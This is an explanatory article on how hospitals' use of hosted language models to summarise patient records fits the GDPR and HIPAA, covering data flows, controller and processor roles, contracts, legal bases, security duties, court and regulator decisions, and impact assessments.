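# Sending Personal and Health Data to Hosted Language Models under the GDPR and Health-Privacy Law

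## What a hosted language model does with a patient's text

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. It can summarise, translate, draft letters and answer questions. The strongest models need more computing power than most organisations own, so people mostly use them as hosted models, which run on servers that an outside company operates and receive the user's text over a network. That company is the host. An organisation that uses the model in its own work, such as a hospital, is the deployer. The text it sends is a prompt, and the model's reply is the output.

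When a prompt describes a patient, privacy law applies to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on information about people. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the US law behind the federal privacy and security rules for medical information. Both laws predate hospitals' use of language models, so much of the difficulty is fitting older legal categories to a new kind of service.

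Suppose a hospital has treated a woman for heart failure. Its discharge letter to her family doctor gives her name, date of birth, diagnosis, and current drugs and doses, and asks the doctor to check her kidney function in two weeks. The hospital's software puts an instruction before the letter, asking for a five-sentence summary, and sends both to a hosted model, which returns the summary a few seconds later.

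Many physicians already use AI for this kind of work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, 30% said they use it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024, and 28% said they use it to summarise charts, up from 12%. The association puts overall use at more than 80%, which slightly overstates use because it includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The share who reported at least one use of their own was 72%.

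In October 2026 the medical journal JAMA published a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, asked about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which holds the usage logs and has an interest in high counts. Just over half of the questions (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. A question about a drug dose need not identify anyone, so the total doesn't show how often clinicians included a patient's details. But Jena told NBC News that a typical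 clinical question describes a patient's profile and other conditions and asks what to do, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

Summarising goes further, because the model needs the record itself. Joel Gordon, chief medical information officer at the Wisconsin hospital system UW Health, told a conference in May 2026 that every chart is now as long as *Moby Dick*, while an emergency physician has minutes to read it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*. The tools save time only if they receive the record, but the law restricts who may see it. In an American Medical Association survey, 86% of physicians called assurances about data privacy important for adopting AI.

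### The legal vocabulary

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Special-category data is more sensitive personal data, including health data. Organisations may process it only on a short list of grounds. The controller, here the hospital, decides why and how to process the data. The processor, normally the host, processes it on the controller's behalf and on its instructions, and the two need a contract.

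HIPAA's central term is protected health information (PHI), which means identifiable health information held by an organisation that the law covers. The law covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process medical claims, and their "business associates", the outside companies that handle PHI for them. A business associate must sign a business associate agreement (BAA) before handling PHI. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (Dhiman, 2026) explains the privacy rule's "minimum necessary" principle as limiting each use or disclosure to the least information that the purpose needs.

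The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation established in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, whatever its business, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information, so it does not cover the chatbot company when the heart-failure patient pastes her own letter into a chatbot at home in Ohio. The GDPR would apply if she did the same in Vienna.

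### The path of the letter

Software encrypts the letter with TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, before it leaves the hospital. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers language models through a service called Bedrock, and its guide *Data protection* sets TLS 1.2 as the minimum version. An internet provider along the route can see that the hospital is exchanging data with the host, and roughly how much, but cannot read the letter.

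TLS encrypts the letter only until it reaches the machine at the other end of the connection, which decrypts it. That machine may not belong to the host. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters internet traffic, to decrypt requests to its US and European addresses in the region the customer chose. Cloudflare is a sub-processor, a company that a processor engages for part of the work, so the first outside computer to hold the readable letter can belong to a company with which the hospital has no contract of its own.

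The host's software then cuts the letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. According to *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), an expert report that the EU's data protection authorities commissioned but did not adopt as their own position, the model next turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures something of the token's meaning. Anyone with the vocabulary can turn the token numbers back into the patient's name and diagnosis, so they offer no secrecy, even though they look like code to a layperson.

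The processor now does arithmetic on these numbers, multiplying and adding the vectors to relate the diuretic on one line to the kidney test on another. Arithmetic on data under ordinary encryption gives meaningless results, so the host must hold the letter in readable form in memory for as long as the model works on it, however well it encrypts the network and the disks. Homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted data, but Dhiman judges it so slow that it suits only narrow, highly sensitive calculations.

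During those seconds, an administrator or intruder with full control of the machine could in principle copy the letter out of memory. Hosts design their systems to prevent this. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model for Bedrock, with exceptions for detecting misuse. A hospital cannot check such a design from the outside unless the hardware supplies evidence, which is the purpose of confidential computing.

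The model itself keeps nothing once the summary is finished. Processing the letter does not change the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, which is why Microsoft calls the models on its Azure cloud "stateless". A model could learn the letter only if someone later trained it on stored prompts, which OpenAI and Microsoft both promise business customers not to do without permission. Anything that remains of the letter is in the software around the model.

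While reading a prompt that contains a patient's text, the model calculates intermediate values for every token, and hosts cache these so that a later prompt with the same opening runs faster. OpenAI may keep them, encrypted, on its GPU servers for up to 24 hours. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, holds them only in memory and deletes them promptly after they expire, according to its *API and data retention*. A person couldn't read the cached values as text, but they derive from the patient's text, so a careful hospital would count them as a copy.

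Abuse logs are a more obvious exposure, since they can contain the letter word for word. Hosts check prompts for misuse, such as attempts to write malicious software, and some store them for that purpose. By default, OpenAI keeps these logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content left out, for instance through zero data retention. Under this setting, the host does not store prompts and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic does not offer the setting by default for its most capable models.

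People may also read logged prompts. On Azure, automated systems check for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts for review, mostly by software and sometimes by people. Microsoft limits human review to authorised employees, who open individual requests from secured workstations after a manager has approved access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees also work there. They see only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, so they are unlikely to see a letter about heart failure. A discharge letter after an overdose or a sexual assault contains many more of the words that content filters screen for, so the most sensitive letters may be the most likely to reach a reviewer.

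The hospital can create longer-lived copies by choosing features that need storage. A letter uploaded to OpenAI as a file stays until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date set by the hospital. Stored conversations also stay until someone deletes them. Overnight bulk processing would suit a day's discharge letters, but Anthropic stores the data for 29 days and excludes the feature from its HIPAA arrangement. Hosts commonly encrypt stored data. This encryption at rest protects the data if someone steals a disk, but the host's own software must still decrypt a file to use it. Microsoft lets customers manage the key for most stored data, which gives them more control over the copy on disk but leaves the copy in working memory readable.

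Tools can also pass patient data to other companies. If the hospital lets the model search the web for a drug interaction, the search query may include details from the letter. OpenAI's BAA does not cover live web search, and the company warns that outside services apply their own retention rules to the data they receive.

### Four ways to reach a model

How many of these points matter depends on how the letter gets to the model. The quickest way is for a doctor to paste it into a chatbot using a personal consumer account. The hospital then has no contract with the host and usually doesn't know about the transfer, and the conversation may stay in the doctor's chat history. Anthropic excludes its consumer plans, including paid ones, from both its HIPAA arrangement and zero data retention.

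Professional tools can raise much the same problem when clinicians sign up individually. OpenEvidence asks for the identification number that the US government issues to healthcare providers, and its core product is free because drug and device companies pay for advertising, as Boing Boing reports. Monument Health, a hospital group in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked the service after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). The group's chief information officer then faced objections to the block, which suggests that some clinicians had come to rely on the tool.

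Under a business contract with the model's developer, the hospital is again a party to the arrangement. Its software sends the letter to the developer's servers, and the developer is both host and processor. A US hospital also signs a BAA. Even then, the contract covers only particular features, not everything the company sells. Anthropic rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature when its HIPAA setting is on. The contract does not cover the Console, Anthropic's web interface for developers, so an engineer who pastes a real letter there to try out a prompt is sending it outside the contract's coverage.

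The hospital can also rent the same model from a cloud provider, often one that already stores its other data. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and does not make prompts available to OpenAI. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot access. The cloud provider, rather than the developer, is then the processor, and the developer never receives the letter.

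However, the company that bills the customer is not always the one that processes the data. The cloud provider is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic is the processor for a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic is also the processor for Claude in Microsoft's Foundry service, although Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models there itself. The terms can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, customers who wanted that model on Bedrock had to let Amazon send their prompts to Anthropic, which would store them for 30 days with human review. By November the terms had changed, and AWS now stores those prompts itself without passing them on, though its own staff may review the ones its software flags.

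Finally, the hospital can install an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, on its own machines. The letter then stays on the hospital's network, and no host, sub-processor or abuse reviewer handles it. The hospital has fewer models to choose from, since the developers of Claude and of OpenAI's leading models do not publish the parameters. It also has to buy and maintain the hardware and do the security work that a host would otherwise do. Prompt logs still exist on a local server, where the hospital's own technicians can open them. Dhiman lists these logs among the copies of patient data that are easy to overlook.

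## Who is responsible when a host processes the data

A hospital that sends discharge letters to a hosted model usually remains legally responsible for them. The GDPR assigns that responsibility to whoever decides what happens to the data, separately for each use. The host can therefore act for the hospital when its model summarizes a letter, but become responsible itself if it later uses a stored copy for its own purposes.

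### The test of who decides

Article 4 of the GDPR defines a controller as the person or organisation that, alone or with others, determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. Organisations that determine these together are joint controllers, and Article 26 requires them to agree openly on who handles which duties.

The purpose is the reason for using the data. The means range from the choice of data to the brand of server, and few controllers choose their own servers. European regulators therefore look at who decides the essential means: whose data to use, which types, how long to keep it, and who may see it. A processor can choose the software, the hardware and the security details without becoming a controller.

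In the example of the heart-failure patient, the hospital wants the summary and decides to send the letter to the model. The host is a processor as long as it uses the letter only to return the summary, even though it picks the machines, knows far more about the model than the hospital does, and probably drafted the contract. Under Article 28(10), a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means of processing counts as the controller for that processing, even if the contract calls it a processor.

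The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, which follow Regulation 2018/1725 (EUDPR), a law with almost the same rules on controllers and processors as the GDPR. In its revised guidance, *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (October 2025), the EDPS says that the industry terms "provider", "developer" and "deployer" do not match the legal roles, and advises institutions to work out the roles case by case.

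Its main example is a recruitment tool that one EU institution builds on an outside company's language model and a second institution buys. The second institution enters its applicants' data and writes the prompts, so it is the controller for that use. The first cannot see into the second's system and is a controller only for its own development work. If the two had built the tool together and fed it data for a shared aim, they would have been joint controllers for the development.

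A host that receives a hospital's letters over the network is a processor of those letters, but a company that sells summarising software to the hospital and never gains access to the letters is not.

### What the contract must contain

Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees that their technical and organisational measures will meet the GDPR's requirements, so a hospital acting as controller has to assess a host before signing a contract. Certificates and approved codes of conduct count as evidence, but the hospital still has to judge whether they cover the service it is buying.

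The contract must state the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of personal data, and the groups of people concerned. It must also impose duties on the host.

| Duty | What it means for the discharge letter |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The host processes the letter only on the hospital's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires something else. |
| Confidentiality | Everyone at the host who may open the letter owes a duty of confidence. |
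| Security | The host takes the measures that Article 32 requires, in proportion to the risk. |
| Sub-processors | The host needs the hospital's written permission to use other companies, places the same duties on them and answers for their failures. |
| Assistance | The host helps the hospital answer patients' requests, report breaches and assess risks. |
| Deletion | When the service ends, the host deletes or returns the data, as the hospital chooses, unless EU or national law requires storage. |
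| Audit | The host supplies the information needed to show compliance and allows inspections. |

The host's duty to delete the data applies only when the service ends. During the contract, the host can keep prompts for 30 days if the hospital's instructions allow it. Those instructions often incorporate the host's standard terms, so a hospital that wants earlier deletion has to ask for it. The hospital can also give general permission for sub-processors. The host then announces each new company in advance and the hospital may object, although objecting to a large host may mean leaving the service.

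The hospital keeps its other duties after it signs the contract with the host. It still has to tell patients how it uses their data, answer their requests and keep the data accurate. Accuracy matters a good deal with language models, which sometimes make false statements. In another example from the EDPS, an institution uses a model to summarise job applicants' CVs, and its staff check every summary against the documents. A hospital has at least as much reason to check the diuretic dose in a five-sentence summary.

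### How the Commission's Microsoft contract fell short

In May 2021, the EDPS began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, a case that shows how much detail these contracts need. *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) reports that the Commission broke Regulation 2018/1725 in how it specified purposes, transferred data abroad and guarded against unauthorised disclosure. The EDPS reprimanded the Commission, ordered it to suspend some transfers, and gave it until 9 December 2024 to bring its use of the software into compliance.

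Under the 2021 licensing agreement, Microsoft could process personal data to provide its services and for its own business operations. In the full decision, the EDPS (2024) objected that the agreement did not show which types of data this involved. The agreement defined the data by the service that produced it, which is circular. Microsoft had declined to publish an inventory of "service generated data", which consists largely of logs covering hundreds of kinds of event, such as opening a file or starting a call. It said a list would expose trade secrets and help attackers. The EDPS answered that the Commission should at least have asked why a confidentiality agreement would not protect Microsoft. The EDPS wanted to see the types of data but did not require a list of every dataset.

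The decision also covered an AI feature the Commission had switched on, which predicts text as the user types. The agreement did not mention AI, and the EDPS held that where processing involves AI or data analytics, the stated purposes must include it. A hospital that rents software from a cloud company should therefore not assume that its existing contract covers a new AI summarising feature added to that software.

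The contract also let Microsoft use data for "ongoing improvement", including improvements to user productivity and to the "efficacy" of the service. The Commission said it understood this to mean better screening for malicious software, faster service and better interfaces. The EDPS replied that this explanation did not bind Microsoft and showed that the contract could have been more specific. A controller that leaves such terms open lets the processor set part of the purpose. The Commission also thought "troubleshooting" covered only the services it had bought, while Microsoft extended it to other services in a letter.

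The EDPS rejected Microsoft's argument that the parties to a processing contract may choose how much detail to give about the types of data and the purposes. The argument was reasonable, because the EU's own standard clauses for such contracts have a blank annex for this information with no instruction about the level of detail, whereas the annex on security requires concrete descriptions. But the EDPS reasoned that a template cannot relax the law's requirements. German data protection authorities, which apply the GDPR itself, had reached similar conclusions about Microsoft's standard contract in November 2022, so regulators would likely read a hospital's contract in the same way.

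The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*, but they also changed the arrangement. Wiewiórowski (2025), the head of the EDPS, ended the case on 11 July 2025 with the letter *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*. He found that the Commission now controlled its use of the software. It had specified the types of data and the purposes, given binding instructions to Microsoft and its sub-processors, and taken measures to keep the terms accurate if Microsoft changed how the services work. Hospitals need a similar term because hosts of language models sometimes change their data handling within months.

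The closure covers only the provisions that the EDPS had examined and does not certify the Commission's compliance as a whole, as the EDPS states in *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025). The Commission has offered the improved terms to other EU institutions, but a hospital would have to negotiate its own.

### The legal basis for sending the letter

Besides a contract with the host, the hospital needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 to process the letter: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not override. A public hospital usually relies on its public task, which EU or national law must lay down. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interests for their official tasks. A private hospital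 can often rely on its contract with the patient or on its legal duty to keep records.

Because the letter concerns health, the hospital also needs an exception to Article 9, which otherwise prohibits processing special-category data. The usual exception is Article 9(2)(h), which covers diagnosis, care and treatment, and the management of health services, on the basis of EU or national law or a contract with a health professional. The people responsible must owe a duty of professional secrecy. A summary for the family doctor falls under care. Scheduling beds or preparing bills falls under management, although national law may add conditions.

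The exception for care is written for health services, so other deployers need a different one. An employer that summarises sick notes would normally rely on the exception for duties under employment law, and an insurer handling a disputed claim might use the one for legal claims.

Patients' consent is a weak legal basis for the processing. It must be freely given, and a hospital patient may not feel able to refuse. Patients can also withdraw consent at any time, after which the hospital must stop the processing that depended on it. The EDPS considers valid consent difficult to obtain for generative AI when an organisation collects data on a large scale or from someone other than the person concerned.

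The hospital does not need an additional legal basis to pass the letter to a processor, because the hospital's own basis covers the host's work as long as the host follows instructions. EU institutions must also assess whether sending the data is necessary and proportionate, and the EDPS faulted the Commission for not doing this even for data sent to Microsoft's Irish subsidiary. The GDPR has no matching article, but its principle of data minimisation raises a similar question: whether the model needs the patient's name and date of birth to write five sentences about her heart.

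### When the host uses prompts for its own purposes

If the host becomes a controller, it needs its own legal basis and its own Article 9 exception, and the hospital must be able to justify disclosing a patient's record to an independent organisation. Three common uses of prompts raise this problem.

A host is most clearly the controller when it trains its next general model on discharge letters, because it does the training to improve a product it sells. The hospital's exception for care does not cover this, since the patient's treatment does not depend on the next model. The host might invoke legitimate interests under Article 6, but Article 9 contains no such exception. The training would need explicit consent from the patients, or perhaps a research exception grounded in EU or national law. Without one of these, disclosing the letters on ordinary business terms is unlawful.

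OpenAI and Microsoft promise not to train on a customer's data without the customer's permission. This is a useful protection, but a hospital administrator who gives that permission by turning on data sharing in the account settings has not obtained patients' consent.

If the hospital commissions a model trained on its own letters for its own use, the host is a processor for the training as well, provided it does not reuse the resulting model. The hospital still needs to justify the training separately from the later use, because the EDPS treats development and deployment as distinct purposes, each needing its own legal basis.

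The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. In February 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, supported the aim of simplification but raised what they called key concerns, according to the EDPB's *Artificial intelligence* page.

A host that uses patient letters to improve its service may be acting for the hospital or for its own purposes. If the model garbles the hospital's medication tables and the host's engineers use a few letters to fix the fault, they are working for the hospital, and the disclosure is lawful if the contract provides for such repairs. If the host studies letters from all its customers to improve the product for everybody, it is acting for its own purposes, and the objections to training also apply.

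The EDPB (2024) draws a similar distinction in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. In assessing what people can reasonably expect, it considers whether the use of someone's data affects only the service that person receives or changes the service for all customers. It also cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that product improvement could outweigh users' interests, because the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. Unlike Facebook's users, who had at least chosen to use Facebook, the heart-failure patient has probably never heard of the host.

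Abuse detection is the least settled of these uses. Checking prompts for misuse is arguably a processor's work, because Article 32 obliges processors to keep their systems secure and the hospital benefits if the host notices that someone has stolen its access key.

On the other hand, much of the scanning looks for customers who break the host's own rules. The host decides what counts as misuse, how long to keep the evidence and which employees may read it. Those are decisions about purpose and essential means, and the hospital cannot reverse them unless the host grants an exemption. A host that stores letters to enforce its own policies is therefore better regarded as a controller. It would then struggle to find an Article 9 exception, since the one for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law.

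A hospital can reduce the uncertainty by obtaining an exemption from storage and human review, or by giving the host instructions that allow monitoring only to protect the service and specify the types of data, the storage period and the reviewers. A general reference to security is not enough, because the EDPS cites earlier European guidance under which "IT-security purposes" is too vague. Precise instructions make the disclosure defensible, but it is doubtful if the host may keep and read letters as its own policies require, even if it never trains on them.

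### Staff with private accounts

When a hospital doctor pastes the letter into a personal chatbot account, the hospital remains the controller for her use of the letter because she is doing its work. The host provides the account on its own consumer terms, so it is normally a controller for whatever it does with the conversation. The disclosure is unlawful even though her purpose is care, because the hospital has neither checked the host nor given it instructions. A doctor who runs her own practice is the controller and needs the contract in her own name.

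Such a disclosure is normally also a personal data breach. Under Article 33, the hospital must report it to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put patients at risk. The hospital also cannot simply blame the doctor. In a 2024 case about the German legal publisher juris, the Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid liability for damages merely because someone under its authority ignored its instructions.

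The Dutch data protection authority warned organisations about this in August 2024, after receiving several reports of breaches through chatbots. In one, an employee of a general practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. In another, an employee of a telecoms company entered a file that included customers' addresses. Such reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, because employers can't report breaches they don't notice.

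Monument Health blocked OpenEvidence because of data a physician had entered while using the tool to support clinical decisions, according to ICT&health, which relays reporting by the health news outlet STAT. The physician was trying to care for patients, which is the purpose for which hospitals hold records, but the hospital still could not accept how the data had been sent.

OpenEvidence offers clinicians a business associate agreement when they sign up individually. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*, a notice the hospital group shows staff before they reach the site, explains that an agreement with one clinician does not cover sharing the hospital's data. MaineHealth tried to negotiate its own agreement but had not reached acceptable terms when it wrote the notice. Staff can still continue to the site after the warning and ask questions that identify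 nobody, but MaineHealth relies on every clinician to leave out identifying details.

Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, has connected OpenEvidence to its electronic health records. It says OpenEvidence will use information from the record only to support care decisions for individual patients and will not store it. This promise is close to what Article 28 of the GDPR requires of a processor. Whether a tool is lawful depends heavily on such arrangements for handling data.

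*OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence has begun to offer hospitals free systemwide integration with their health records, so such arrangements may now spread. A European hospital considering a free tool of this kind should ask how the company earns its money. If the company used prompts to choose which drug advertisement a doctor sees, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would be a controller for that use.

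### Models that someone else trained

Deployers also have to consider the people whose data was used to train the model. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from that text. The discharge letter therefore involves both the patients in the prompts and the people in the training data. The EDPB tells regulators to consider the risks to each group separately.

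The EDPB's opinion covers the case where a developer trained a model unlawfully, the model still contains personal data, and another organisation then deploys it. The deployer is responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing. Regulators should therefore check whether the deployer appropriately assessed how the model was developed, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement. How detailed the assessment must be depends on the risks that the deployment creates for the people in the training data.

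The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law. The EDPB allows regulators to consider this declaration but not to treat it as conclusive. If the deployer relies on legitimate interests, unlawful training by the developer also weighs against the deployer in the balancing of interests, though filters that stop the model from revealing personal data can count in the deployer's favour.

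If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of its later use. The developer's claim is not enough to establish anonymity. The EDPS considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting a person's data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. It advises institutions to ask any supplier that claims anonymity what controls support the claim. Even if the model is fully anonymous, the hospital keeps its own duties, because the GDPR applies to the letters it sends to the model.

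These demands are hard to meet in full because a hospital cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, and developers publish little about it. The hospital can request the developer's documentation, search for decisions by regulators and courts, and keep a record of both. This would probably satisfy a regulator in most cases, because the EDPB's criteria focus on what the deployer could not have ignored.

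The hospital should also plan for losing the model. If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order the developer to erase the dataset or, if proportionate, the model itself. A hospital whose discharge process depends on that model would then have to replace it at short notice, although the hospital had done nothing wrong.

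## What the GDPR counts as appropriate protection

Even with a sound contract and a legal basis, a hospital must keep the discharge letter safe, and so must the host. Article 32 of the GDPR requires both to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". The GDPR does not list approved products, so the hospital has to judge what is enough, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

### The factors in Article 32

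Under Article 32, controllers and processors must take account of the state of the art, the cost of a measure, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risk to people. (HIPAA's security rule also scales with risk.)

The state of the art is roughly what good security practice offers at the time, so a hospital whose system was secure enough in 2020 can fall short in 2026 without having changed anything. According to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, Ireland's data protection regulator now treats multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof, such as a code from a phone) as a baseline standard. Confidential computing is less common, so a hospital can more easily justify doing without it, at least for now.

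Under Article 32, cost matters only in relation to risk. A hospital could avoid an outside host by buying its own machines, but it does not have to spend a large sum to remove a small risk. Login codes cost far less, and a hospital could hardly cite their cost as a reason not to use them.

Under Article 32, hospitals must consider the risk to patients as well as the ransom demands and computer outages their IT departments are used to worrying about. For example, a woman with heart failure could be harmed if her employer learned her diagnosis. The GDPR's recitals list discrimination, identity theft and loss of professional secrecy among the possible harms.

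Article 32 gives examples of suitable measures: pseudonymisation and encryption; keeping systems confidential, intact and available; restoring access after an incident; and testing the measures regularly. They apply "as appropriate", so none is compulsory in every case, although a hospital that sent letters over the internet without encryption would have no serious defence. Availability is easy to forget with a hosted model, but a ward that uses one to write discharge letters still has to produce them when the service fails.

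### Sending less in the first place

Article 25 also requires the controller to build data protection into a system, both when choosing it and while using it. By default, the system should process only the personal data needed for each purpose. This limit applies to how much data the system collects, what it does with it, how long it keeps it and who can access it. A hospital acting as controller is therefore responsible even if the host's product comes with 30 days of logging switched on.

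Under the data minimisation principle in Article 5, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. To write five sentences for the family doctor, the model needs the diagnosis, the drugs, the doses and the request for a kidney test. It doesn't need the patient's name, which the hospital's software can add back to the finished summary, and it can use her age instead of her date of birth. Removing these details is a useful security measure even if the letter remains personal data.

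The GDPR also requires the data to be "adequate", which limits how much the software can remove. If it removes too much, such as a drug allergy in an old note, the summary may be dangerous. Deciding what to remove is harder for tools that read the whole chart, because they are useful partly for finding things nobody thought to look for. There is probably no general rule for how much of a chart to send. The hospital has to decide for each task, and it should write down its reasons because it may have to produce them.

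### Who has to prove that protection was appropriate

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of the country's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

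On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) a series of questions, which it answered in December 2023. According to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), this was the first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security rules.

The CJEU held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the controller's measures were inappropriate. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, which implies that some risk will remain. Controllers must also be able to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate, a duty that would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

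But the controller must prove that its security was appropriate, including when a victim sues for damages. The judges reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to show what was wrong with the controller's security. The woman in Sofia, for example, was unlikely to know how the tax agency configured its servers.

A court first identifies the risks of a breach, how likely they are and how they could affect people. It then checks whether the controller's measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. The controller has some discretion, but the court must look at how it applied the measures and what effect they had in practice, so a hospital cannot rely on a written policy requiring login codes if it exempted half its doctors.

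National courts need not always order an expert's report, since a recent review by an independent authority may make one unnecessary. If they do order a report, they cannot simply adopt its conclusion.

The agency had argued that it was not liable because criminals had done the damage, but the CJEU rejected this as a general excuse. A controller escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible, for instance because no failing of its own caused the harm. The court also accepted that a person's well-founded fear that their data will be misused can itself be damage that deserves compensation.

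A hospital that uses a hosted model must, as controller, be able to prove appropriate security for the processing the host carries out on its behalf, as well as for its own systems. If an intruder copied discharge letters from the host's abuse logs, the hospital would have to show why it considered the host secure and, if it could have had the letters excluded from those logs, why it did not. Patients would not have to explain how the intruder got in. Certificates alone would not be enough proof, so the hospital should keep dated records of the settings it chose, the host's audit reports and the reasons for its decisions.

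### A fine for basic failures

In summer 2025, an attacker logged in to the patient record system of Hôpital Privé de la Loire, a private hospital in France, and gained access to the data of 524,867 patients, including some health data. The attacker also obtained data on 202,246 people whom patients had named as trusted contacts. The case illustrates the security failures that regulators punish in hospitals, though it did not involve a language model.

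The French regulator, the CNIL, fined the hospital €500,000 on 3 September 2026. The CNIL's *Health data breach* (2026) explains that doctors from outside the hospital could log in without multi-factor authentication or a virtual private network (an encrypted connection that admits only authorised users), and the attacker exploited this. The hospital also did not restrict each record to the professionals treating that patient, so one stolen account gave access to every patient's records. Nobody noticed for several days because the hospital had no way to detect unusual activity quickly.

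The hospital also broke Article 34, which requires controllers to tell people about a breach that puts them at high risk. It informed the patients but not their trusted contacts. When it set the fine, the CNIL considered the hospital's poor grasp of essential security principles, the number of people affected, the type of data and the hospital's finances. The fine comes to less than one euro per patient. The CNIL also gave the hospital between three and 15 months to finish its improvements.

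All of these failures lay in ordinary access control, which a hospital needs whether or not it uses AI. A summarising tool increases the risk because it normally reads the records through its own account. If that account can open every chart, someone who steals its credentials is in the same position as the Loire attacker. A hospital can prevent this by letting the tool open only the records that the doctor using it may see.

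### When a hospital needs an impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis that a controller must complete before starting any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a replacement for the older system, in which organisations notified regulators in advance. Article 35 requires an assessment for large-scale processing of special-category data or criminal records, large-scale monitoring of public places, and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious effects.

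A hospital that routinely sends discharge letters to a model processes health data on a large scale, so it needs a data protection impact assessment. Using a model to decide which patients to admit might also count as automated evaluation, but using one to write a summary for a family doctor normally does not.

A doctor working alone does not process patient records on a large scale, according to a GDPR recital. But European regulators use nine criteria for less obvious cases, and processing that meets two of them usually needs an assessment. Sensitive data and innovative technology are both on the list, so the lone doctor probably needs one too. The hospital meets at least two more of the criteria, because it works on a large scale and its patients are vulnerable.

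The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. One assessment can cover similar operations, so the hospital does not need a new one for every ward. The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and seek patients' views where appropriate. It must also review the assessment at least when the risk changes. A host's new terms can change the risk, as when Anthropic began and then stopped receiving prompts from some Bedrock customers within a few months in 2026.

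If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing starts. The regulator has eight weeks to reply, or up to 14 in complex cases. Skipping a compulsory assessment or consultation can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

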